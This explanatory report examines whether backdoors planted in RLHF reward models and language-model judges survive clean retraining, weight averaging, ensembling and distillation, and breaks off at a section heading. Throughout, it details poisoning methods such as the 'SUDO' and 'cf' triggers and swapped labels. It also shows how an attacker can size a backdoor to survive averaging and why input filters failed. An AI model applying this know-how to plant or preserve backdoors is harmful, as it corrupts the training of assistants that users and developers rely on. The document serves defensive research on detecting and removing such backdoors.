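# Whether backdoors in reward models survive clean retraining, weight averaging, ensembling and distillation

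## Reward models, planted triggers and how survival is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how much people would like a response to a given prompt. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of turning a raw language model into a helpful and harmless assistant. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. Some developers instead use a judge, a language model that grades a response in text or picks the better of two.

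A reward model's score steers what the language model learns, so a fault in the reward model can spread to the assistant. An attacker who controls a little of the training data, or who publishes a tampered model for others to download, can plant a backdoor, which is a learned link between a trigger (a word, phrase or style) and wrong scores. Scores on other inputs stay nearly unchanged. Developers often train a reward model further, average its weights with those of other models, combine its scores with other scores, or use it to label data for a new model. Whether a backdoor survives these operations is mostly an open question, with few direct tests but a good deal of indirect evidence.

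### Training on comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt and used every pair in the ranking as a comparison. Their reward model was a language model with its final, word-producing layer removed, and it output a single number.

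The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A to a given prompt. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

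loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

The margin is the difference in the bracket, the reward of the better response minus the reward of the worse one. The loss is about 0.13 for a margin of 2 and about 2.13 for a margin of −2.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so it would not change if a model added 5 to the reward of every response, or any amount that depends only on the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the loss as "invariant to shifts in reward" and shifts the rewards before reinforcement learning so that human-written demonstrations average zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean reward of the language model's own responses to the same prompt. A raw reward of 3.7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another reward from the same model.

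### Planting a trigger

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack as having two stages. The attacker injects the backdoor during training and later activates it by supplying the trigger. Published triggers range from single characters and rare words such as "cf" to sentence structure and literary style.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is the standard demonstration for reward models. It considers a malicious annotator who changes only the training data. Rando and Tramèr started from Anthropic data in which people had compared pairs of responses for harmlessness. In a randomly chosen share of the comparisons, called the poisoning rate, they appended the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the harmful response counted as the preferred one.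 They then trained reward models on the mixture in the ordinary way, starting from Llama 2 language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model twice on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once with the prompts unchanged and once with "SUDO" at the end of every prompt. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which the harmless response receives the higher reward.

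| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Rando and Tramèr summarise this as a fall from 75% to 44% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% (212 comparisons), and to roughly 30% at 4%. The 0.5% result is about the mean of the two model sizes. Accuracy without the trigger held even when 10% of the comparisons were poisoned. A developer who checked such a model on an ordinary test set would see nothing wrong. An accuracy of 74% is respectable for this task, since human annotators often disagree with one another.

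Accuracy below 50% suggests that the trigger reverses verdicts, because scrambling the scores would only bring accuracy to about 50%. Reversing every verdict of a model with 74% accuracy would bring it to 26%. The 7B model at 10% poisoning has 27.2% accuracy, which is close to complete reversal and leaves the attacker little to gain. At 0.5% poisoning, the reversal is only partial. The margins are also evidence of reversal. In clean models, Rando and Tramèr found a strong positive correlation between a pair's margin without the trigger and its margin with the trigger. As the poisoning rate rose, the correlation turned negative and grew stronger, so the pairs with the largest correct margins tended to become the worst errors.

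The choice of trigger word hardly mattered, since six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, showed similar trends. Transferring the backdoor from the reward model to the language model was harder and required a poisoning rate of about 5% in the main experiments. A backdoor that survives in a reward model therefore puts the assistant at risk but may not harm it.

Rando and Tramèr released their code and their most important poisoned models. Their group at ETH Zurich, SPY Lab, shares the 7B reward model poisoned with "SUDO" at a 10% rate through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anyone who accepts the conditions can download it, so other researchers can try to repair a backdoored reward model they did not build.

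### Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the response

"SUDO" sits in the prompt, and both responses in a comparison share the prompt. If the word simply added a fixed amount to the reward, it would add it on both sides and the amount would cancel in the margin. To change a verdict, the backdoor has to reverse the ordering of the responses: whatever normally raises the reward must lower it when the trigger is present. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) puts this formally. Let x be the prompt, t the trigger, and A and B two responses of which people prefer A, with or without t. The backdoor works on this triple if

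r(x, A) > r(x, B), yet r(x + t, A) < r(x + t, B).

A trigger in the response can change the ranking more easily, because only one of the two responses carries it. The reward model can learn to add a fixed bonus b for the trigger, and the worse response wins whenever b exceeds the margin. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) reports an attack that put "GOOD!" in front of responses in 1% of the training comparisons and labelled those responses as preferred. The attack was tested on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and a LLaMA model with 7 billion, trained on four datasets. On average, the triggered response won in about 86% of the test pairs in which it should have lost. Clean accuracy fell by two percentage points for the small model and by less than one for the large one. Without poisoning, the same models have accuracies of 70% and 75%, so they already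 rank the worse response higher in a quarter or more of ordinary pairs, and the trigger accounts only for the rest of the 86%.

The authors doubted that anyone could carry out this attack in practice, because most institutions carefully select and guard their training data. That objection is fair for a malicious annotator, but it doesn't cover the case raised in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, where the victim downloads an already poisoned model from a public repository. Whatever the developer then does to the model may be the only safeguard.

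The position of the trigger also affects what happens in reinforcement learning. A response trigger can affect the reward on any prompt if the language model happens to write it, but a prompt trigger acts only where the training prompts contain it. This is why Rando and Tramèr had to assume that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning. A bonus and a reversal may also fade at different rates under the same treatment, so a result about "GOOD!" is weak evidence about "SUDO".

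### Four operations and why developers perform them

Clean fine-tuning means further training of a backdoored model on data without poisoned examples. Developers usually train reward models further because they become outdated. A reward model learns from comparisons of an earlier language model's responses, and as reinforcement learning changes the language model, its responses become less like those in the comparisons. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) adds a training step to restore the reward model's ability to distinguish between newer responses. OpenAI's researchers collected new comparisons of responses from their best current language model and trained a new reward model on them.

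Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, train each new reward model from the same base checkpoint instead of fine-tuning the previous one, so a backdoor in the previous model's weights does not carry over. But the variant that worked best in their experiments pools the comparisons from all rounds so far. If an early round contained poisoned comparisons, every later reward model would be trained on them too. Clean fine-tuning in the strict sense requires the developer to continue from the backdoored weights and train on data without the poisoned comparisons.

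Weight averaging, or merging, combines several models with the same architecture into one whose parameters are a weighted mean of theirs. An output ensemble keeps the models separate and combines their scores by mean, median, minimum or vote. Developers of reward models use both against overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to exploit quirks of the reward model to get high scores for responses that people do not like better. Taking the mean reduces the effect of a quirk that only one model has, and taking the minimum means a response scores well only if every model scores it highly. An ensemble has to run all its models on every response, so Wolf and colleagues also test the averaged model, which takes no more compute to run than a single one. Merging can also combine the skills of different judges. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *BadJudge* that developers already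 merge a judge that grades single responses with one that compares two.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the scores or labels of an existing one, the teacher. A teacher can label far more comparisons than paid annotators, and the student can be much smaller. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) generated 278,496 pairs of responses and used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to label the higher-reward response in each pair as the winner. Wolf and colleagues trained reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on the labels of a 7-billion-parameter one. They used the larger model as an inexpensive substitute for human annotators, but the procedure is still distillation. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, only its scores or labels on texts the developer chose.

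### Measuring what remains

Four quantities describe the state of a backdoor before and after such an operation.

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For a reward model this usually means that the worse response wins. Tong and colleagues, whose attacker wants high grades from a judge, count only the top grade, 5 out of 5.
- Accuracy on triggered pairs is the share of comparisons with the trigger present in which the better response still gets the higher reward. Where the attacker wants the worse response to win, it is simply the complement of attack success.
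- Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model agrees with the reference label. It shows whether a repair has damaged the model's ordinary work.
- Trigger effect is the change in a reward or margin caused by adding the trigger and nothing else. For a response trigger it is r(x, y + t) − r(x, y). For a prompt trigger only the change in the margin is informative, since a shift common to both responses cancels.

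Attack success and accuracy depend only on which response the reward model scores higher, so they change only when the margin between the two scores crosses zero. Suppose the better response leads by 2 and a trigger on the worse response adds 3. The margin becomes −1 and the attack succeeds. Clean fine-tuning then shrinks the bonus from 3 to 1.5, so the margin becomes 0.5 and the attack fails. On a test set of such pairs, attack success would fall from 100% to 0% with half of the trigger effect still in place. A pair with a lead of only 1 would still be ranked wrongly. More seriously, reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so a language model would still receive 1.5 extra reward for writing the trigger word, whether or not any ranking changes.

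Tong and colleagues found something similar. Their poisoned judge gave the top grade to 93.8% of triggered responses before clean fine-tuning and to 6.25% after it. But the mean grade, which poisoning had raised from 1.51 to 4.9, fell only to 2.79, so more than a third of the inflation remained. Some of this may reflect general leniency rather than the trigger, because fine-tuning also lowered the judge's clean accuracy from 45% to 35%. Grading the same responses with the trigger deleted would separate the two effects.

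Studies outside reward modelling have also found that a low attack success rate does not show that a backdoor is gone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that backdoors persisted in defended models with low activation rates, and that the more of a backdoor remained, the more easily attackers could reactivate it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns against treating even a very low attack success rate as proof of removal. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate in a vision-language model that had been repaired by pruning.

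A preference can also show clearly in a model's margins but only partly in its behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes language models trained directly on comparisons, 10% of them poisoned. The models learned to assign higher probability to the poisoned responses, but this only partly affected what they wrote for new prompts, and attack success stayed limited.

A reward model with no backdoor may still show a trigger effect, because a trigger like "GOOD!" is a word of praise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows that appending reassuring phrases to worse responses and warnings to better ones can flip verdicts with no planted trigger. The effect should therefore be compared with that of a model trained the same way but without the poisoned data. It should also be measured relative to the typical margin on clean pairs, because an operation that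 halves every reward halves the trigger effect without removing any of the backdoor.

Few experiments report all of this, and the available evidence varies in how directly it addresses the question. The most direct evidence comes from tests on backdoored scalar reward models, including work on repairing the "SUDO" model, but there are very few such tests. Tests on backdoored judges come next. They use real triggers and cover both fine-tuning and merging, but a judge produces text and a coarse grade, whereas a scalar reward model produces a continuous score. Studies of averaging and ensembling on mislabelled comparisons use reward models and the relevant operations, but the errors are not tied to a trigger, so success against them may not extend to a backdoor. The largest group of experiments concerns other backdoored models, mainly language models and classifiers, which developers have fine-tuned,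 merged and distilled. Findings about their generated text or class labels may not transfer to a learned ranking. Mathematical analysis can show what each operation should do to a trigger effect under stated assumptions, but not how closely trained networks meet those assumptions.

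## What theory predicts for retraining, averaging, ensembling and distillation

A reward model simple enough to solve by hand shows what each of the four operations should do to a trigger effect. Suppose the reward of a response y to a prompt x is its quality plus a bonus b if the response carries the trigger:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · t(y)

Here q is the quality score, and t(y) is 1 if the response contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose b is 4 and the better of two responses scores 1 higher in quality, so the clean margin is 1. These numbers are invented for illustration.

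Without the trigger, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the worse response a probability of sigmoid(−1), about 0.27, of winning. Adding the trigger to the worse response changes the margin to 1 − 4 = −3 and raises that probability to sigmoid(3), about 0.95. If the developer ranks responses by score, the triggered response wins every pair with a clean margin below 4, but the probability still shows how close a pair is to changing order. For reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is b.

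### Further training on clean comparisons

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which makes the effect of a single comparison easy to calculate. In the toy model the margin is

m = q(better) − q(worse) + b · [t(better) − t(worse)]

and the loss is −log sigmoid(m). Training moves each parameter in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to it. For the bonus, that derivative is

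d(loss)/db = −sigmoid(−m) · [t(better) − t(worse)]

If neither response contains the trigger, the bracket is zero, so the derivative is zero for any b. Training on clean comparisons would therefore leave b at 4, however many were used.

Only weight decay shrinks b. This common training setting reduces every parameter at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay strength of 0.1, b loses a millionth of its value per step. It falls from 4 to 3.96 after 10,000 steps and takes about 1.4 million steps to reach 1, where the triggered pair becomes a tie. Weight decay also shrinks the parameters behind the quality score, but clean comparisons push those back up, while nothing restores b. Clean fine-tuning would therefore remove this backdoor eventually, but it would take more steps than a developer is likely to run.

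The attack can start to fail even if the bonus b stays at 4. The loss keeps falling as margins grow, so further training may widen the clean margin from 1 to, say, 5, and the worse response then loses by 1 even with the trigger. The bonus has shrunk from 4 times the clean margin to 0.8 times, but a language model could still collect the full bonus.

More clean data does not solve this, since models with b = 0 and b = 4 make identical predictions on every clean pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many results showing that training recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, but these results do not apply to a parameter that has no effect on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data", and *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness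 of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) warns that preference models that behave similarly on the training set may assign drastically different probabilities to unseen comparisons.

Correctly labelled comparisons that contain the trigger give a very different result. If the trigger is on the worse response, the bracket is −1 and the derivative is sigmoid(3), about 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. With a step size of 0.1, b falls from 4 to 1 in about 40 steps. But if the trigger appears only on worse responses, the loss keeps falling as b turns negative, and the model ends up penalising the trigger, which would be a nuisance with a phrase as ordinary as "GOOD!". Putting the trigger on the better response in half of the pairs avoids this, because the average loss is then lowest at b = 0. This approach requires the developer to know the trigger or guess something close to it.

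A deep network has no separate parameter for the trigger, so clean retraining can change the trigger's effect despite the zero gradient. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The first layer, B, turns an input x into a few features, Bx, and the last layer, the head v, combines the features into one output, v · Bx. They showed that training does not change Bu for any direction u at right angles to all the training inputs. But training does change v, which all inputs share, so the output for u still changes. Their proof is for regression with squared error, but the Bradley-Terry gradient for B has the same structure, with the difference between two responses in place of a single input.

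Let u be what the trigger adds to a response, with Bu = (2, 1) and the head v = (1, 2). The trigger effect is then 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Clean fine-tuning could lower the effect to 2.5 by moving the head to (0.5, 1.5), or raise it to 5 by moving the head to (1.5, 2). The clean loss doesn't penalise a larger trigger effect. The effect changes only as a by-product of fitting other inputs, and theory doesn't predict whether it will rise or fall.

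I would not expect a large drift when a developer continues training a finished reward model.

Each comparison's gradient is scaled by sigmoid(−m), where m is the reward margin. This factor is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently barely change its parameters. Kumar and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, starting from a fitted head instead of a random one reduced the change in features by a factor of 10 to 100, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A finished reward model already has a fitted head. A higher learning rate or comparisons from a new domain would change the model more.

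Real triggers also overlap with ordinary text. "GOOD!" resembles the praise in many normal responses, so clean comparisons in which the worse response contains praise will slightly reduce the trigger's bonus. This effect is weaker for a rare string such as "cf". If a token never occurs in the clean data, its entry in the network's vocabulary table receives no gradient, although the layers that read the entry still change.

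### Averaging with clean models

If a developer averages the scores of one backdoored reward model and k − 1 clean ones, the backdoor's bonus shrinks from b to b/k. A triggered response then gets a mean reward of q + b/k, where q is the quality score on which all k models agree.

| Models averaged (k) | Remaining bonus | Margin, trigger on worse response | Probability that the worse response wins |
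|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Clean models only | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

With five models, the better response again scores higher, but only narrowly, and the trigger still adds 0.8 to the average reward. Ranking a pair correctly takes more than eight models if the clean margin is 0.5, and more than 40 if it is 0.1.

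An attacker who expects averaging can plant a larger bonus. With b = 20, averaging five models leaves a bonus of 4, the same as the original bonus in the example. An attacker who publishes a finished model can make b as large as they like, although one who can only poison training data has limited control over it. Rescaling each model's rewards on clean text before averaging offers no protection, because the bonus does not appear on clean text.

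A trigger in the prompt needs a slightly different toy model, because a bonus added to both responses cancels in the margin. Suppose the poisoned model multiplies the quality score by −1 whenever the prompt contains the trigger. The clean margin of 1 becomes −1, and the worse response wins with probability 0.73. Averaging the poisoned model with k − 1 clean models gives a margin of 1 − 2/k. Two models give a tie, and five give a margin of 0.6, at which the worse response wins with probability 0.35. The reversed margin is proportional to the clean margin, so three models in total are enough to restore the right order in every pair, however close. If the attacker multiplies by −3 instead, five models are needed. Clean fine-tuning works no better against this reversal than against a bonus, because the multiplier does not enter the loss for prompts without the trigger and so its gradient is zero.

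### From averaged scores to averaged weights

These results apply to an output ensemble that takes the mean. Weight averaging is a different operation, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The usual link between them is a first-order argument, which Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state as a lemma. Let θ1 to θk be the parameters of the models and θ̄ their mean. If the models are close together, the output of model i on a given input is approximately

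f(θi) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · (θi − θ̄)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Now average both sides over the models. The last term vanishes, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and the mean of the outputs is approximately the output of the mean. The error grows with the square of the distance between the models. A trigger effect is a difference between two outputs, so it should also shrink to about b/k.

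Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, apply the same reasoning to reward models. They stress that it depends on shared pre-training and fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) also notes that averaging usually reduces accuracy only slightly when the models share part of their training trajectory. If averaging failed in this way, a developer would probably notice, because the merged model would do badly on clean text too.

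A failure that affects only triggered text would be harder to spot. *Model soups* (2022), which studied averages of fine-tuned models, mostly image classifiers, found that models fine-tuned with high learning rates can be separated by a barrier of high error. It also approximates the difference in loss between a two-model average and the matching ensemble. One term always favours the ensemble, and is small when the two models give similar outputs or when the averaged model is confident. A backdoored model and a clean one give similar outputs on clean text and very different ones on triggered text. Close agreement between averaging and ensembling on a clean test set is therefore weak evidence of how they compare on triggered text.

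In a two-layer example, the result of averaging depends on whether the clean model already detects the trigger. Let the trigger effect be a × v, where a is how strongly the early layers detect the trigger and v is the weight that the head gives to the detection. The poisoned model has a = 2 and v = 2, so its effect is 4. If the clean model has learned neither part (a = 0, v = 0), the average has a = 1 and v = 1, and the effect is 1 rather than the 2 that the first-order argument predicts. If the clean model already detects the trigger word from pre-training but gives the detection no weight (a = 2, v = 0), the average has a = 2 and v = 1, and the effect is 2, as predicted.

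Because the trigger effect is the product of a and v, averaging can also create an effect that neither model had. A model with a = 4 and v = 0 has no trigger effect, and neither does one with a = 0 and v = 4. Their average has a = 2 and v = 2, which gives an effect of 4.

The reward-model paper by Ramé and colleagues contains a more general version of this calculation. In their simplified two-layer network, a feature that each training run learns with probability p has weight p in a large mean ensemble, but p² after weight averaging, or p to the power L with L layers. One poisoned model among k corresponds to p = 1/k, so weight averaging would leave a bonus of b/k². With two models the bonus is 1, which produces a tie in the toy pair. With five it is 0.16, and the worse response wins with probability 0.30. By this calculation, weight averaging weakens a backdoor in a single model more than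 ensembling does. The derivation assumes that a run learns each feature fully or not at all and that features do not overlap. Models fine-tuned from one starting point share most of their features, so b/k² seems too low an estimate when the trigger is a word already covered in pre-training. Experiments on merged judges partly test this prediction.

### Mean, median and minimum

When an ensemble takes the mean of its members' scores, one poisoned member can shift the result a little. Under other rules, that member can have no effect or decide the result, depending on the attacker's goal. In an example with five members, every clean member scores the better response 1 and the worse response 0. The table shows the margin after the scores are combined, and a negative margin means the worse response wins.

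| Rule | One member adds 4 to the worse response | One member takes 4 from the better response | All five add 4 to the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Minimum | 1 | −3 | −3 |

The median removes most of the effect of a single poisoned member, whether the backdoor raises or lowers that member's score. Real clean members disagree, so the median would still move slightly, from one clean score to the next. The median fails once three of the five members are poisoned.

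Taking the minimum blocks an inflated score but lets any single member lower the ensemble's score, so it is a poor defence if the trigger lowers the reward of good responses. It is also vulnerable to prompt triggers. A shift common to both responses cancels when they are compared, so a poisoned member can reverse their order and also subtract 10 from both scores. Its scores are then the lowest for each response, and the ensemble reproduces its ranking exactly. Subtracting each member's mean reward for the prompt removes this shift and, in the toy pair, leaves a tie.

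None of these rules helps when all members have learned the same backdoor, which is the likely outcome if a developer trains five reward models on one poisoned dataset. The 2022 analysis by Ramé and colleagues explains why. For M models from similar training runs, it breaks down the expected squared error after weight averaging as

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

plus a small term for the distance between the models. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs. Variance measures how much single runs scatter around that average, and covariance how far they scatter together. Adding models reduces the variance term but leaves the bias as it was. A trigger that every run learns is bias.

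Weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Poisoned comparisons create a similar situation, because the link between the trigger and the preferred response holds throughout training but not afterwards.

The attack can survive even if some runs learn the trigger better than others. If the five bonuses are 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the mean and median are 4 and the minimum is 3, and each is enough to reverse the toy pair. Combining models should help more at low poisoning rates, where some runs may miss the trigger. If only half of them learn it, a large mean ensemble would have a bonus of 2, and weight averaging would give a bonus of 1 under the p² rule. Randomly mislabelled comparisons are an easier problem because each run can memorise them differently.

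### Guarantees from splitting the data

Training ensemble members on different data avoids a shared backdoor and allows a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k shards, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A fixed function of each example's content assigns it to a shard, so adding or removing one example changes one shard and at most one vote.

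With reward models, 50 models would each train on a fiftieth of the comparisons and vote on which of two responses is better. Suppose the vote is 40 to 10. If poisoning flips 14 of the 40 votes, the result is 26 to 24 and the verdict stands. Flipping a fifteenth would produce a tie. The certificate is half the gap between the two counts, rounded down, with one vote subtracted from the gap before halving if a tie would go to the other side. In that case, the certificate here is (40 − 10 − 1)/2 = 14.5, rounded down to 14. Since the gap cannot exceed the number of shards, k, no certificate can exceed k/2.

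*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data. This condition is plausible for "SUDO" but less plausible for "GOOD!", which may also sway a clean reward model.

The guarantee is weak against an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, which alters existing comparisons. Levine and Feizi count an alteration as one removal plus one insertion, because the altered example may land in a different shard. A certificate of 14 therefore covers only seven alterations in the worst case. Levine and Feizi have a stronger variant for attackers who only flip labels, but it doesn't apply here because appending "SUDO" also changes the prompt.

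Even the smallest attack in Rando and Tramèr's main results used 212 poisoned comparisons. If these are split among 50 shards at random, each shard has a 0.98^212, or about 1.4%, chance of receiving none of them. On average, 0.7 of the 50 shards stay clean, far fewer than the certificate needs.

The attack might still fail. The 212 poisoned comparisons were 0.5% of the data, so the full set had about 42,400, and each shard would get about 850, four of them poisoned. The theorem doesn't show whether four examples can plant a backdoor in a model trained on 850, so this would have to be tested.

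More shards would raise the upper limit on the certificate. To withstand 212 insertions, a developer would need a unanimous vote from at least 425 shards, with about 100 comparisons in each. To withstand 212 alterations, they would need a unanimous vote from at least 849 shards, with about 50 comparisons in each. A reward model trained on so little data would probably be poor, and unanimous votes would be hard to get on a task where good models are right about 75% of the time.

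In Levine and Feizi's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, accuracy fell from 70% with 50 shards to 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000. At least half of the test images were provably safe against nine insertions or deletions with 50 shards, and against five with 250. The method did much better on the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, where 1,200 shards gave 96% accuracy and at least half of the test images were provably safe against 448 insertions or deletions.

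*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by using each example in several overlapping subsets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. If the conjecture holds, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible, as long as the members learn from as few examples as possible, so better voting schemes may not add much. The way to improve would then be to use reward models that need fewer comparisons, for instance because they start from a strong pre-trained model, which would itself have to be clean.

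In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) offer a different guarantee, for a model that learns from a stream of feedback. The attacker sees the model's parameters at every step and, with a fixed probability, replaces the next data point with one of their choice. The guarantee is an upper limit on the attacker's long-run average success, such as the model's average error on a chosen set of inputs. The framework is general, but Bose and colleagues can compute the limit only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers.

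Their reward model is therefore much simpler than those in use. BERT, a small language model from 2018, turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They trained it on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, rather than on comparisons. In their image experiments, the target inputs are ordinary data, and a limit on average error over ordinary data does not restrict the model's behavior on inputs with a trigger. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, so their certificates do not apply to reward models like the poisoned Llama 2 ones.

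### Distillation on data without the trigger

For distillation, the toy model gives the most favourable prediction of all. Let the backdoored model be the teacher and let s(x, y) be the student's reward. If the student learns from the teacher's scores, a common loss for each response is

[s(x, y) − q(x, y) − b · t(y)]²

On text without the trigger, t(y) is zero and b drops out, so teachers with b = 0, b = 4 and b = 400 produce the same scores and the same loss. Given the same starting weights and the same order of examples, they produce exactly the same student. This also holds if the student trains on the teacher's labels instead of its scores, because the teacher's ranking of clean pairs does not depend on b. Clean fine-tuning also leaves b out of the loss, but the model being fine-tuned starts with b in its weights, while a student with fresh weights does not.

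The prediction assumes that the transfer data, the texts that the teacher scores, do not contain the trigger. That is hard to ensure when the trigger is a common phrase or a style. If the responses come from a language model already trained against the backdoored teacher, many may contain the trigger because the teacher rewarded it. In the toy model, the student eventually learns the full bonus from any nonzero share of triggered text, since the squared loss is lowest when the student's bonus equals the teacher's, which is 4. A smaller share only slows the learning.

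Distillation can use so many labelled pairs that a trigger matters even if it appears in only a small share of them. If one in a thousand of the 278,496 teacher-labelled pairs in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had the trigger on the worse response, a backdoored teacher could mislabel about 278 pairs. That is more than the 212 poisoned comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, although the mislabelled pairs would be spread through a much larger dataset.

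The toy model also assumes that the backdoor doesn't affect the teacher's scores on clean text. A real teacher may give a small bonus to words that resemble the trigger. The student can learn that bonus from clean data and may extend it to the trigger itself.

Distillation can also fail to remove a backdoor because of the student's starting weights. A developer who builds the student from some of the teacher's layers copies part of the backdoor, and the problem becomes one of clean fine-tuning. Even a student that shares only the teacher's original initialisation may inherit more than the toy model predicts, a possibility that distillation experiments have examined.

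Finally, a student may still respond to the trigger even if its loss does not depend on b. If the analysis by Kumar and colleagues carries over, training on clean text barely changes the student's features for the trigger, but changes to the head alter the reward computed from them. The student's response to "GOOD!" would then come from its own pre-training and some accidental changes during training.

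## Experiments on backdoored language-model judges

Experiments on judges provide one of the few direct tests of how closely trained networks follow these predictions. *BadJudge*, which Tong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, appears to be the only study that plants triggers in judges and then tries to remove them. It covers clean fine-tuning and weight averaging, but not output ensembles or distillation.

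Merging reduced attack success "to near 0%", as the abstract reports, for a judge that grades one response at a time. But a pairwise judge, which picks the better of two responses, still chose the attacker's response 58.8% of the time after merging. That result appears in an appendix, although the pairwise judge's task is closer to a reward model's.

### How the judges acquired the backdoor

Tong and colleagues trained both judges from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the grading judge on 100,000 responses, each with written feedback and a grade from 1 to 5. They trained the pairwise judge on similar data in which the feedback compares two responses and ends by naming the better one. Both judges write feedback before giving a verdict.

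The researchers poisoned 10% of the training examples. They tried three triggers, namely the rare word "cf", a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure, but they tested repairs only on "cf". They also varied how much the attacker controls:

- Minimal access represents someone who plants text on websites that a developer later collects. This attacker cannot choose the grades, so the researchers added "cf" only to responses that already had a 5.
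- Partial access represents a malicious annotator. The researchers added "cf" to a random set of examples and changed all their grades to 5.
- Full access represents someone who publishes a poisoned model for download. The researchers added "cf" only to examples with grades below 5 and changed those grades to 5, so that only the trigger could explain the top grade.

The attacker used a separate language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to begin every answer with the trigger that activates the backdoor. This model answered 80 open-ended prompts from MT-Bench, a standard test set. For the grading judge, attack success is the share of these answers that received a 5. For the pairwise judge, it is the share that the judge preferred to answers from Google's Gemma model. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free answers on which the judge gave the same verdict as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.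 GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answers a mean grade of about 1.6, so the backdoor had plenty of room to inflate their grades.

Filtering out triggered inputs did not work. A filter for words that make a sentence improbable flagged 94% of the inputs with "cf", but also 82.5% of those without it. Another filter, for words that abruptly change the judge's internal activations, caught none of the inputs with "cf". Tong and colleagues therefore concentrated on repairing the judge.

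### Repairing the grading judge

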